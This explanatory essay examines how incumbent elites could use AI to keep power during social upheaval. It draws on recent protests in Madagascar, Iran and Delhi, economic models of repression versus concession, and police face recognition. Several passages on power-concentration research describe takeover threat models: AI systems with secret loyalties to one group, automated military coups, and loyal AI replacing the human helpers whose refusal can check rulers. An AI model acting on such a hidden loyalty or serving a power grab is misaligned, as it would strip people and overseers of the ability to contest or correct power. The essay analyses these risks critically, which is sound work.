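# How incumbent elites could use AI to keep political and cultural power during social upheaval

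## Incumbent elites and what keeps them in power

An incumbent elite is the small group that already holds decisive political, economic or cultural power when an upheaval begins. Such groups have long kept their position with police, money and friendly newspapers. Artificial intelligence can now also pick a face out of a crowd, read millions of messages, and do some of the work that rulers used to need people for. How much this helps them depends on what was already keeping them in power. Madagascar's government, for example, lost the one thing it could not do without in the autumn of 2025.

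Young people in Madagascar began protesting on 25 September 2025 over power cuts and water shortages. President Andry Rajoelina sacked the government and appointed a new prime minister, but the protests continued. On Saturday 11 October, officers of CAPSAT, an army unit, announced in a video that all military orders would now come from their headquarters. They urged the rest of the security forces to refuse "orders to shoot", according to DW's *Madagascar* (2025). By Monday, three sources had told Reuters (2025) that the president had fled. On Tuesday, parliament voted to impeach him and a colonel announced on national television that the army had taken power, according to Taha's *Madagascar protests* (2025).

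To stay in power, President Rajoelina needed people to carry out his orders, and he could no longer rely on that once the army unit CAPSAT changed sides. He still had his title and his staff, and he had put loyalists into other army units. But CAPSAT, though not a front-line unit, runs personnel, logistics and technical services, and an army cannot do much without those.

Iran's rulers faced a larger revolt ten weeks later and survived it. Protests over soaring prices began on 28 December 2025. The government replaced the head of the central bank and offered a small monthly stipend to the poorest, but this did not calm the protesters. From 8 January it shut down the internet, and the security forces put the protests down with gunfire. *Brutal suppression of protests in Iran* (Strachota, 2026) cites moderate estimates of around 13,000 demonstrators killed. An Iranian official had earlier put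 the toll at about 2,000. The Wall Street Journal's *The 48 Hours When Iran’s Future Hung in the Balance* (2026) concludes that the uprising came close to succeeding. *Why Iran's clerical establishment still holds as protests rage* (Nakhoul, 2026) reported no sign of fracture in the security elite, whose Revolutionary Guards and Basij militia together number close to a million people. Iran differs from Madagascar in many other ways, so comparing them proves little by itself. Still, concessions failed in both countries, and the governments' fates diverged when armed men had to decide whether to obey.

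### Controlling the population and keeping the helpers

The political scientist Milan Svolik argues in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) that every dictator faces two conflicts. The first, which he calls the problem of authoritarian control, is with the majority, whom the regime shuts out of power. The second, the problem of authoritarian power-sharing, is with the dictator's own allies. Dictators rarely have the resources to govern alone, so they rely on a ruling coalition of generals, party figures and old elites, any of whom may turn on them.

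In Svolik's data, regime insiders removed most of the authoritarian leaders who were forced from office. Between 1946 and 2008, 316 leaders lost office by some route other than natural death or a constitutional procedure, and the manner is clear for 303 of them. Regime insiders removed 205, and popular uprisings removed 32. Another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, 20 were assassinated, and 16 were removed by foreign intervention. These figures probably understate the effect of protest, because any removal by an insider is counted as a coup, and insiders often act because of mass protests. Madagascar's colonel would presumably count as an insider, although he probably would not have taken power without the three weeks of protest that came before.

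Repression, meaning anything that makes it harder or riskier to oppose those in power, connects the two problems because soldiers who can crush an uprising can also remove the ruler who sent them. Once a regime cannot survive without them, they can demand concessions. Svolik's examples include the Egyptian army, which runs a group of businesses, and the Honduran army, which won complete control over its budget and leadership positions. The Tunisian president Ben Ali kept his military small and badly equipped to avoid this dependence, but a ruler who faces mass, organised and potentially violent opposition cannot do the same.

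Svolik wrote about dictatorships, where no independent authority can enforce a bargain between the ruler and his allies, and violence is always available as a last resort. Democracies have courts and elections, which make losing power much safer, but their leaders still need helpers. A prime minister depends on officials and party colleagues. Stead and Hobbs point out in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026) that company heads have also had to rely on boards and senior executives.

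Upheaval makes both problems worse. As unrest grows, the regime relies more on police and soldiers, who can then demand more in return. If the cause is an economic shock, the government also has less money to buy off the crowd or the generals. Each helper has to guess whether the regime will still exist next month, because somebody who shoots protesters for a government that then falls may be held responsible. That guess depends heavily on what the other helpers seem likely to do. So defection, the refusal of soldiers, police, officials or allies to go on serving, can be absent for years and then spread within days.

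In December 1989, after riots in the Romanian town of Timişoara, Nicolae Ceauşescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn them, and the crowd of roughly 100,000 demanded that he resign. He promised higher salaries, and when that failed he ordered the security forces to clear the square. Protests spread across the country, and the army refused to keep using force. Within three days he was under arrest, and he and his wife were soon executed after a summary military trial. In January 2026, analysts looked for signs that Iran's security forces were also becoming less loyal. *Is Iran at a Tipping Point?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists such signs as heavy use of elite units because ordinary ones no longer suffice, breaks in the chain of command, and refusals to carry out orders. It found few credible indications of high-level defections.

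Incumbents have become better at surviving protest, and nobody is sure why. In allAfrica (2026), Ida Rudolfsen and Marianne Dahl, who study protest and democratisation, describe a statistical study of mass mobilisation in autocracies from 1900 to 2019. They define mass mobilisation as a sustained, organised campaign of more than 1,000 people that aims to change the regime or remove the government or leader. Before 1980, such campaigns made rulers more likely to fall, but not more likely to give way to a democracy. From the early 1980s until about 2011, they were strongly associated with both regime change and democracy. After 2011, both links disappear. The researchers found little support for several obvious explanations, including changes in state repression and in the size of campaigns, but they describe their measures as fairly crude. The decline began around 2011 and the data end in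 2019, so something other than chatbots like ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, was already weakening protest.

### Who the incumbents are

A social upheaval is a period in which mass protest, economic shock or collapsing trust makes a change of rulers or rules possible. Protests large enough that they might qualify are common, and most happen outside outright dictatorships. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Global Protest Tracker* counted over 107 significant antigovernment protests in the twelve months to September 2026, about 17 of them in countries that are not free.

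People with something to lose in such a period want different things. A ruling party wants to stay in office, though in a working democracy it can lose an election and win a later one. Security services want budgets, autonomy and protection from prosecution, and these interests can outlast any president. For example, CAPSAT backed the revolt that brought Rajoelina to power in 2009, then helped to bring him down sixteen years later. Media and platform owners want audiences, revenue and tolerable regulation. Heads of AI companies want customers, computing power and room to build. Their position is unusually strong for such a young industry. According to Stead and Hobbs, Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

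These groups sometimes cooperate and sometimes fight. Stead and Hobbs treat the recent dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War as an early warning of struggles over who controls AI. A government that wants to use AI against its opponents may therefore need a company's consent, which gives it one more helper to keep loyal.

Some incumbents hold mainly cultural power, meaning influence over what a society treats as true, normal and respectable. In a crisis, this power affects what people will put up with. In January 2026 Iranian officials described protesters as "terrorists" and foreign-linked agents. According to RUSI, this label lowered the regime's threshold for using lethal force. Describing the protests as a security threat also seems to have brought government supporters, many of them afraid of chaos, out to their own rallies. The officials could do this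 without AI because they had state media and an audience that partly believed them.

### Entrenchment, seizure and ordinary government

Entrenchment means making an existing hold on power harder to contest or reverse, by lawful or unlawful means. It comes in degrees. Stead and Hobbs define the far end of the scale, which they call extreme AI-driven power concentration, and their definition has three parts:

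- AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, whether economic, political, military or ideological. Better access to models or chips could do this, and so could combining AI with an advantage the actor already has, such as a security apparatus.
- The actor uses that power to severely disempower a majority of people.
- The disempowerment becomes structurally entrenched, producing "a self-reinforcing order that cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed".

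All three conditions have to hold, which excludes many cases. A company that earns a fortune from a popular chatbot has acquired power without necessarily disempowering anyone. A party that wins one election with the help of AI but can lose the next has not entrenched its power. Stead and Hobbs are also considering the world as a whole, so a government that used AI to make itself impossible to remove in one mid-sized country would be entrenched, but probably not in the extreme sense.

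The third part of the definition connects most directly with Svolik's work. Stead and Hobbs list several ways power could lock in. One is that loyal AI systems could replace the ruling coalition and carry out a leader's will directly. Another is that automating labour, soldiering and law enforcement would take away the leverage people have because rulers need their cooperation. Either change would reduce the problem of power-sharing, which has ended most dictators' careers.

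In *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar distinguishes deliberate power grabs from slower processes that need no plot. In a power grab, someone uses AI to take control of an institution, for example through an automated military coup or an AI system with a secret loyalty (a hidden disposition to serve one person or group). The slower processes are economic and epistemic (affecting what people can know). If AI companies supplied most of a government's revenue, the government would have less reason to care about citizens whose work and taxes it no longer needed. If most people understood events through AI systems that a few organisations control, they might fail to notice that power was concentrating or to coordinate against it.

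In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar described a scenario in which the United States still holds elections, but biased AI systems run by big technology companies help the parties choose candidates, the candidates compete over handouts, and a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment. Because nobody has abolished any institution, this kind of concentration of power would be much harder to date than a coup, and harder to prove.

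Hadshar's argument depends heavily on AI that can do most or all human work. She told Qureshi that if AI never advanced beyond its level at the time, she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power, only about the moderate kind already seen in history. She also accepts that almost everyone, including many of today's elites, would lose from the extreme version, which is a strong reason to expect resistance. A successful power grab would not be enough to meet her standard for extreme concentration, because no single institution, not even the most powerful government, currently makes all the important decisions.

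Entrenchment by incumbents also differs from seizure by newcomers. The colonel who took over in Antananarivo seized power, while a president who cancels an election is entrenching himself, even if the method looks much like a coup. The distinction depends on whether a person already holds power when the upheaval begins, so the same person can be a newcomer in one upheaval and an incumbent in another. Rajoelina was the mayor of the capital leading crowds against the president in 2009, and the president facing crowds in 2025. The distinction matters for AI because incumbents start with things that newcomers have to capture, such as police databases, the state's budget and the authority to sign contracts.

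Most government use of AI does not entrench the people in charge. A tax office that answers letters with a chatbot, or a hospital system that uses AI to read scans, may make a government more popular and so help it stay in office, but voters can still remove that government, and its successor inherits the same tools. AI entrenches the people in charge when it makes it harder to vote against them, organise against them, report on them, sue them, or refuse their orders. The same system can do both kinds of work. Cameras used to find a missing child can also be used to find a protest organiser, and how they are used depends mostly on who may search the footage, whom they may search for, and who checks the searches.

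### The technology

Face matching is one of the four technologies that matter most here, and it is mainly relevant to controlling populations. Software converts a picture of a face into a list of numbers, so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. It then compares a face from a camera with those on a watchlist, the database of people the operator is looking for, and reports a match when the similarity passes a threshold that the operator sets. A low threshold produces more false matches, while a high one misses more people who are on the watchlist.

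A large language model, the technology behind chatbots, is an AI system that learns to read and write by predicting the next piece of text across a vast body of writing. It can also summarise, translate and sort text, so a small office can use one to go through more messages than a large team of human censors could read.

Post-training is the later stage of training, in which a developer shapes how the model answers and what it refuses. The developer typically gives the model examples of good answers and rewards it for responses that people or other models rate highly. This process can also give the model a political slant, on purpose or by accident.

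A system prompt contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The company that operates the chatbot writes it, and users usually do not see it. The company can change the prompt without retraining the model, so editing one sentence can alter what millions of people read the same day.

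## Why threatened elites repress or concede, and how AI changes the choice

The governments of Iran and Madagascar offered concessions during their recent upheavals, but the offers failed. A concession is money, rights or a share of power that an elite gives up to reduce a threat. In *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson built an influential model of why elites make concessions. A simplified version of the model needs only a few numbers, and AI could change most of them.

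In the model, a rich elite holds power, and everyone else (the masses) can influence it only by threatening revolution. A revolution permanently destroys part of the economy, leaves the elite with nothing, and lets the masses share the rest. In *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence* (Acemoglu, 2024), the elite takes a share θ of all income, and a revolution would destroy a share μ. The masses have 1 − θ without a revolution and 1 − μ after one, so they gain from a revolution when the elite takes more than it would destroy (θ > μ).

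### A worked example

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, of which the elite takes 60 and the masses get 40. A revolution would destroy half the economy and leave the masses 50 to share, so they would gain 10 by revolting. The elite can remove that incentive by handing over 10, a sixth of its income. It can also repress, but it would have to pay the security forces and would lose business to curfews and internet shutdowns. It represses only if this costs less than 10. If repression would cost 20% of the elite's income, or 12, conceding is cheaper.

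| What changes | Masses have now | Masses would have after a revolution | Concession needed | Cost of repression | Elite's cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 50 | 10 | 12 | Concede |
| Repression costs 10% of elite income instead of 20% | 40 | 50 | 10 | 6 | Repress |
| Revolution destroys 60 instead of 50 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 12 | Do nothing |
| Automation cuts the masses' share to 30 | 30 | 50 | 20 | 14 | Repress |

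If AI halves the cost of repression, perhaps because software replaces many informers, the elite represses and keeps 54 instead of 50. The masses stay at 40. The country is 6 poorer than it would have been with the concession, but the elite is 4 richer. The elite's choice changes only because the cost falls below a sixth of its income. If the cost had fallen from 40% to 20%, the elite would still have conceded. It would have repressed even without AI if the cost had started at 15%, so a fall to 5% would only have made it richer. Evidence that surveillance has become cheaper therefore does not show, by itself, that governments will switch to repression.

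AI might also make revolution less attractive. If a revolution would destroy 60, the masses have nothing to gain from one. Lower odds of success have the same effect. In the original model every attempt succeeds, but suppose a failed one leaves the masses with 20. If the chance of success is p, they can expect 50p + 20(1 − p), which is more than the 40 they already have only when p is above two-thirds. With an 80% chance they can expect 44, so a concession of 4 is enough to stop them. Below two-thirds, the elite doesn't have to offer anything. This would be the hardest effect of AI to observe, because there would be no crackdown or concession to record, and observers could mistake the lack of unrest for contentment.

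Automation changes the choice even if repression gets no cheaper. When the masses' share falls to 30, they need another 20 to match what a revolution would bring. The elite now has 70, so the concession has risen from a sixth of its income to more than a quarter. Repression still costs 20% of elite income, or 14, so an elite that would previously have conceded now represses.

### Promises made under threat

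The example assumes that the threat never goes away, so a payment of 10 a year is enough. Real threats fade as crowds go home and organisers fall out, and the elite then has no reason to keep paying. Acemoglu and Robinson's central point is that the masses can foresee this while they are still in the streets.

Suppose people value next year's income at 90% of this year's, and the conditions for a revolution return with a one-in-ten chance each year. A revolution would give the masses an extra 10 every year, which is worth 100 to them today. To match that, an elite that pays only in dangerous years would have to pay about 53 in each of them, out of an income of 60. If dangerous years come only one time in twenty, it would have to pay about 69, which is more than it has, so no payment it could believably promise would be enough.

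Extending the vote gets around this. The masses can threaten the elite for only a few weeks or months, but with the vote, a poor majority can keep setting taxes every year after the crowds have gone. Historians and economists often discuss Britain's Reform Act of 1832 in these terms. Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Democratization or Repression*, argue that the masses may read a minor concession as a sign of weakness and demand more, which leaves the elite to choose between repression and full democracy. The monthly stipend that Iran's government offered had both problems, since it was small and nothing guaranteed that it would continue.

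But the elite also pays for repression only in dangerous years. At 12 each time, that is far cheaper than paying 53, and cheaper than giving up 10 every year for good. On these numbers, repression would have to cost nearly nine-tenths of the elite's income in a dangerous year before extending the vote became the better choice. Repression compares so well because it always works in the model. If it had an 8% chance of failing in each dangerous year, and failure cost the elite everything, the elite would do better to extend the vote, provided that voters settled for 10 a year. A small chance that soldiers will disobey can therefore matter more than the whole police budget. So AI could help an elite more by making repression reliable than by making it cheap.

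The historical evidence fits the theory reasonably well. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) cites a study by Aidt and Jensen, who found that extensions of the vote across Europe between 1820 and 1938 tracked signs of revolutionary threat. As Acemoglu describes their method, they related the share of adults who could vote to a measure of the threat, controlling for fixed differences between countries and changes common to all of them. Something else could have caused both the unrest and the reforms, so they also used events in neighbouring countries to isolate the effect of the threat. This helps, but a revolution in a neighbouring country may also lead to reform by spreading ideas, not only by making elites afraid.

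Economists have other explanations for why elites extended the vote. Some think a wider electorate reduced the costly exchange of favours for political support. Others think owners of capital shared power as part of investing in a better-educated workforce. Acemoglu notes that democracies collect more tax but seem to reduce inequality little, if at all. This fits poorly with a theory in which the vote matters because it guarantees redistribution.

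Elites also combine repression with concessions, which the worked example does not allow. In the 1880s the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced social insurance to win over supporters of the socialist party while banning the party itself. An AI system that could tell committed organisers from people who mainly wanted cheaper food would make this combination easier, because a government could then arrest the organisers and pay the others.

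### When machines replace the people who might revolt

The simple model treats the masses as if they made one decision together. In reality, each person has to guess whether enough others will turn up. Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, include this problem in a model where firms can replace workers with machines. Each worker has a rough private impression of how strong the regime is and decides whether to join a revolt. The chance that the regime survives works out as

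(w + c) / b

where w is the wage that a worker forgoes by revolting, c is any other cost of taking part, and b is the benefit of having joined a revolt that succeeds. If w is 4, c is 1 and b is 10, the regime has a 50% chance of surviving. AI could push this chance in either direction. If cameras that identify protesters raise c to 3, it goes up to 70%. If automation halves the wage instead, it falls to 30%, because workers have less to lose. It would probably fall further, since automation also increases the income from capital that a successful revolt would seize.

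*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) makes a similar case in words. It argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term, because it will increase the number of redundant and disaffected citizens and because AI agents cannot feel loyalty to a regime. The argument about redundant citizens is stronger, because a government needs its machines to follow orders reliably, and it is not clear that they must feel anything to do that.

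Acemoglu and colleagues then ask what a state would do if it served only the owners of capital. It could hold back automation, much as some nineteenth-century rulers blocked railways. It would have a reason to, because a firm that replaces its workers ignores the small increase in everyone's risk of revolution. It could also tax income to fund public services that workers would lose by revolting, or it could repress them.

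Their main result is that automation and repression encourage each other. As machines take over more work, the state has to redistribute more to keep the risk of revolt down. Repression costs a fixed share of output however far automation has gone. A state that has paid for repression can also automate more freely, which makes a return to redistribution more expensive. In the main version of the model, as capital accumulates, the state ends up repressing if

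β > α / [4(1 − χ)(1 − R)]

Here β is the reward for a successful revolt relative to income from capital, α is how much workers value each unit of public spending, χ is the chance that a revolt succeeds despite repression, and R is the share of output that repression uses up. In one illustration, β is 2.5, α is 3, χ is 0.05 and R is 0.6, which makes the right-hand side about 1.97, so the state eventually represses. In an extension that starts from a democracy, capital owners come to support a coup as their capital grows.

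AI might also make concessions cheaper. Growth alone does not help much. If output in the worked example doubles and nothing else changes, the concession doubles, but so do the elite's income and the amount a revolution would win. But AI could lower the cost of things people want, such as medical advice or teaching. In the illustration, raising α from 3 to 4 lifts the right-hand side of the formula to about 2.63, and the state redistributes instead. In the automated economy of the worked example, suppose services worth 20 to the masses cost the elite only 10 to provide. That is less than the 14 it would spend on repression, so it concedes. If AI has also halved the cost of repression, to 7, the elite represses. The outcome depends on whether AI for services such as medical care gets cheaper faster than AI for surveillance.

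Abundance could also reduce unrest if people judge their lives mainly against what they had before, rather than against what they could gain by seizing the elite's wealth. An economy that made everyone twice as rich might then be fairly calm, even if a few people became a thousand times richer. The models leave this possibility out.

The prediction of long-run repression also fits poorly with much of the twentieth century, when many rich countries accumulated vast capital and built welfare states. A defender of the model could reply that automation never went far enough to test it, since workers were still needed. Even so, governments have responded to similar threats in different ways. Acemoglu and colleagues note that the Mexican state repressed miners who feared losing their work to machines, while the US authorities found ways to compensate miners after the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943.

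### Workers, taxpayers and soldiers

People can put pressure on an elite without revolting, because the elite needs them to run the economy and the administration, pay taxes, and fight in wars. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that modern states serve their citizens largely as a by-product of this need. Elections are the most visible way citizens influence the state, but the paper argues that the state's dependence on citizens may matter even more. If AI took over citizens' work, their pressure on the elite could weaken.

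In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people produce a return and can threaten the position of those in charge. A state that taxes wages gains from schools, roads and reliable courts because they make its citizens more productive. A company that cannot find enough programmers offers them high salaries and free meals. If AI could do the work more cheaply, these investments would no longer pay off, and Drago and Laine expect governments and companies to stop making them.

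Their main comparison is with rentier states, which live mostly off a resource such as oil and depend much less on taxing their citizens. Scholars disagree about whether rulers of such states will keep the population quiet with generous welfare or keep the money and neglect everyone else. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who found an example of each. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person per year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single autocrat for decades. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small circle kept control of the oil money.

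Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Oil rulers prefer to share wealth with as few people as possible, but a credible threat can push them to build a welfare state, as it did in Oman. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model well. Oil removes much of the economic reason to look after people, so a ruler's generosity depends more on fear. If AI also weakened that reason by lowering the value of labour, the balance between protest and repression would matter more than it does now.

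Drago and Laine doubt that fear would be enough. A regime that buys people off can return to repression later, the same problem of broken promises that Acemoglu and Robinson describe. They also expect AI to let states spot nearly all major threats, and cheap autonomous drones to make armed uprisings hopeless. Their conclusion depends heavily on these strong assumptions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes a similar criticism of *Gradual Disempowerment*, which it says deals only briefly with conflict and assumes that AI-enhanced security forces will hold off a revolution. It also points out that some people would side with the elite. Employees of AI companies and their suppliers might depend on the AI economy for their living and defend it. An elite with such allies could make concessions to them alone, which would cost much less than paying everyone.

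Norway is the usual counterexample. It is a stable democracy, yet it gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and has a sovereign wealth fund of more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine reply that Norway already had a strong democracy and a capable, honest civil service before it found oil. They cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly high levels of democracy beforehand did not. A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and the Democratic Republic of Congo, another of Drago and Laine's examples, differ in too many ways to show that institutions made the difference. That objection is fair, although Masi and Ricciuti's study of many countries is better evidence than a comparison of two.

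Norway's experience suggests that a well-run democracy can receive a large income that does not come from its people's work and still serve them. But most of Norway's revenue comes from other sources, and Norwegians still staff its hospitals, ministries and army. Its experience therefore cannot show that a democracy would last if its citizens were economically unnecessary, and nobody has seen such a democracy.

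Some differences between AI and oil could weaken elites' reasons to concede, while another could strengthen them. Oil money pays soldiers and officials, who can still refuse orders, whereas AI might replace some of them. Oil also runs out, so its owners have a reason to develop the rest of the economy, and AI's owners may not have that reason. But oil exporters can sell abroad even if their own people are poor, while AI that impoverished most people would leave fewer customers everywhere. Gilles Saint-Paul's *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (2025) models an economy where AI eliminates skilled work and the middle class disappears. Demand for mass-produced goods may then fall, which would hurt the owners of capital and give them a reason to redistribute even without protest. Drago and Laine answer that much of the economy could eventually do without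 human consumers, as companies and states traded energy, land and computing power among themselves. That might happen, but owners of today's consumer businesses would have to accept large losses during the transition.

### How much leverage people still have

These arguments all concern an economy much more automated than today's. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, published in September 2026, defines transformative AI as AI that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than humans, and states that this "has not occurred yet". According to Kulveit and colleagues, workers' share of income in the United States has stayed near 60% for about a century. Forecasts do not settle how quickly this might change. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) found that current models differ widely on which occupations are vulnerable.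 Work by the economists Korinek and Suh, described in Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, suggests that wages may keep rising if automation is slow enough, but that they collapse if there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do and machines reach it.

A national average can obscure who has leverage. People get leverage from being hard to replace in work that the elite cannot do without for long. A government could lose much of its tax revenue from office workers and still depend completely on a few thousand power engineers. It could also maintain full employment while automating the tasks that matter most in a crisis. CAPSAT, the army unit that turned against Madagascar's president, was only a small part of the country's workforce.

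Voters have another kind of leverage. Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, points out that the Americans who fear becoming a permanent underclass still have considerable political power. Their government could tax or expropriate AI companies, or restrict automation by law, so the companies have good reason to compromise. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* predicts that voters who feel shut out of a booming economy will be furious and might stop the boom altogether. This reaction could come well before full automation, while people still have most of their bargaining power.

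Concessions are harder to fund in the 193 countries that, by Leicht's count, have no leading AI company to tax. AI could still hurt their workers, because foreign rivals would use it to produce goods more cheaply, and much of the new revenue would go to the United States. Their governments would then have angrier people to satisfy and less money to offer them. In terms of the worked example, the concession would grow while the elite's income did not, so repression would become relatively attractive even to a government that had never bought an advanced AI system.

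Universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, is popular among technology entrepreneurs as an answer to these problems. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that such payments would shift the burden onto the state. People who no longer earned anything would depend on the government to keep paying them at a time when it needed them less. Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning about broken promises applies here too, so people bargaining now would be safer with something harder to take back than a monthly payment, such as their own shares in AI companies or a constitutional right to an income. Even those would protect people only if courts enforced them and officials carried out the rulings.

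## How police use AI to identify and deter protesters

Police can make joining a protest riskier by identifying who was there, and in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, that added risk helps a regime survive. Police have long used informers and photographs to identify protesters, but someone had to recognise each face. Facial recognition software can now check everyone who passes a camera, although its mistakes add up quickly in a large crowd.

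### From a camera to an arrest

In live face recognition, a camera films the crowd and software picks out the faces in each frame. Bad light, a steep angle or a mask can spoil the image. The software then turns each face into a list of numbers, called a template, and checks it against the watchlist. If the watchlist has the wrong name on a photograph, even a perfect match will identify the wrong person.

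When a match's similarity score passes the threshold, the system alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop the person, follow them or just record that they were there. The chance that the match is correct also depends on how many listed people are in the crowd, so a score of 80% does not mean an 80% chance that the system has found the right person.

Suppose 50,000 people attend a protest and 100 of them are on the watchlist. The system recognises 90% of the listed people and wrongly matches 0.1% of everyone else. It produces 90 correct alerts and about 50 false ones, so more than a third of the alerts are wrong.

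| Change to the example | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 50 | 64% |
| Only 10 listed people attend | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| Lower threshold (95% hits, 1% false matches) | 95 | 499 | 16% |
| Higher threshold (70% hits, 0.01% false matches) | 70 | 5 | 93% |
| Watchlist grows from 20,000 to 350,000 people | 90 | about 870 | 9% |

A longer watchlist causes more false alerts because each passer-by has more chances to resemble somebody on it. The last row assumes that every comparison carries the same small risk of error and that none of the extra people on the list attend. In reality some would attend, adding correct alerts too. The two list sizes are realistic, as official accounts of the Delhi police's database have ranged from 20,000 to over 350,000 criminal records (Sinha, 2026, *India's CJP Protests Meet Internet Shutdowns and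 Pervasive Surveillance*).

The best threshold for an alert depends on what the police want. False alerts waste officers' time and may embarrass them in court if the police plan to arrest people, but they matter much less if the police mainly want people to feel watched.

### The student protests in Delhi

On 3 May 2026, about 2.2 million people sat NEET, the exam for roughly 130,000 places in India's medical schools. The authorities soon found that the exam paper had probably leaked and voided the results. Around the same time, India's chief justice compared young people without jobs to cockroaches and parasites. The remark inspired the Cockroach Janta Party, which began as a meme mocking the governing Bharatiya Janata Party. The exam scandal turned the meme into a movement, according to *In Modi's India, somebody is always watching* (Inzamam and Kar, 2026). In June, tens of thousands of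 students joined protests at Jantar Mantar, Delhi's best-known protest site, to demand that the education minister, Dharmendra Pradhan, resign.

While covering the protests as journalists, Inzamam and Kar saw AI-enabled cameras along the streets, a permanent surveillance tower, several drones, and photographers hired by the police. A police van named Ikshana carried eight cameras and matched faces against police databases in real time. BOOM's *Smile, You're At A Protest* describes a second vehicle that pulled in footage from nearby cameras and displayed match scores on a screen. Some officers wore smart glasses that could compare faces with more than 10,000 profiles stored on a phone. Others used a handheld device to fingerprint protesters and journalists they had not arrested.

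The glasses worked without a network connection, so police could keep identifying people while the authorities suspended mobile internet and jammed signals around protest sites. These measures also prevented people there from broadcasting what the police were doing. Some students responded by using apps that pass messages between nearby phones by Bluetooth.

On 20 July the students marched towards parliament. According to Chaturvedi's *India dispatch*, police used tear gas and batons when protesters tried to push through the barricades. Petitioners later accused the police of also using pellet guns and electric batons. The police denied using excessive force. Within days they placed four face recognition units at the protest site's entrances and exits. Police sources told The Pioneer (*Delhi Police deploy facial recognition system at Jantar Mantar*, 2026) that the units would find wanted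 criminals and known offenders who might "infiltrate the protest". If the system found a match, it would alert the relevant police unit, which could then take legal action.

The police later defended the system in an affidavit to the Supreme Court as a legitimate and proportionate way to keep order. According to Roy's *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*, they said that it does not create or keep a profile of every person present, and that it captures only the faces of people already booked for offences. The second claim cannot be literally true of the scanning, because the software has to make a template of every face to check it against the list. The first could be true if the software immediately deletes the templates that don't match, but BOOM found no independent audit that anyone could use to check the system.

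On 23 July the journalist Ila Kazmi filmed a screen inside one of the vans. It appeared to show protesters' faces beside names, matching photographs and match probabilities. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *The Surveillance State Comes to India’s Gen Z Protests* (2026) points out that if the system could name ordinary protesters, police might be searching national identity databases as well as criminal ones. The clip was too short to show whether they were.

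Some students may never have reached the site. William Tharien, a 19-year-old who had sat the exam, told Inzamam and Kar that he saw police detaining students at a metro station after recognising them from footage by details such as their bags. This is one student's account, and it describes officers recognising people by eye, which would have required cameras but not face matching. Amnesty International also accuses the authorities of using barricades, transport disruption and a communication blackout to suppress the protest. Such measures can keep people away whether or not they fear the cameras, so attendance figures alone would not show how many people the cameras deterred.

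A police officer told The Week (2026) that the technology "acts as a strong deterrent" against people who might misuse the protest. Some students reported a broader threat, that police would send their photographs to parents, universities and future employers. This could cause a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful speech or protest because they expect to be watched or punished. The threat would work even if the face matching was poor, since parents can recognise their child in a photograph without software.

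Tharien said he always felt watched but went to the protests regularly. Feminism in India's *Watched, But Not Deterred* (2026) describes Amisha, a student who hid her face on 20 July mainly because her conservative family might see her online. Interviews at a protest cannot measure deterrence because they miss the people who stayed away. The minister resigned on 25 July despite the surveillance, but it may have more effect on the next protest, now that students know about the cameras. Economists have tried to measure the effect of surveillance on protest by comparing Chinese police purchases of surveillance AI with later unrest.

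### The 2,873 people on the list

Delhi's police said that the system had identified 2,873 people between 20 and 26 July. Accounts of who they were conflict:

- Unnamed officers told Hindustan Times' *Police identify 2,873 protesters with ‘criminal backgrounds’* (2026) that all 2,873 had alleged criminal antecedents and that nearly 989 had links to "heinous offences". The newspaper could not verify this.
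- The legal scholars Bajpai and Balyan (2026), in *Crowd, Database And Citizen*, write that only 989 had previous criminal records.
- On 3 August Solicitor General Tushar Mehta, who represented the government in court, spoke of more than 2,700 people with grave antecedents, according to Outlook India (2026).

A breakdown of the police figures probably explains most of the confusion. Civilsdaily's *Police camera 'caught' murder, rape accused at Jantar Mantar protest* reports that 1,884 of the 2,873 people are not listed under any named serious offence, which leaves 989. These 989 are probably the people with links to serious crimes, and the rest have other entries in police databases. The police did not specify whether even the 989 had been convicted or only named in a case.

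Many of the people on the list may not have been at the protest. A newspaper checked police, jail and court records for 205 of them and found that at least 25 were in Delhi prisons when the system placed them at Jantar Mantar. Outlook India's *Jantar Mantar Protest* (2026) also reports the 25 cases.

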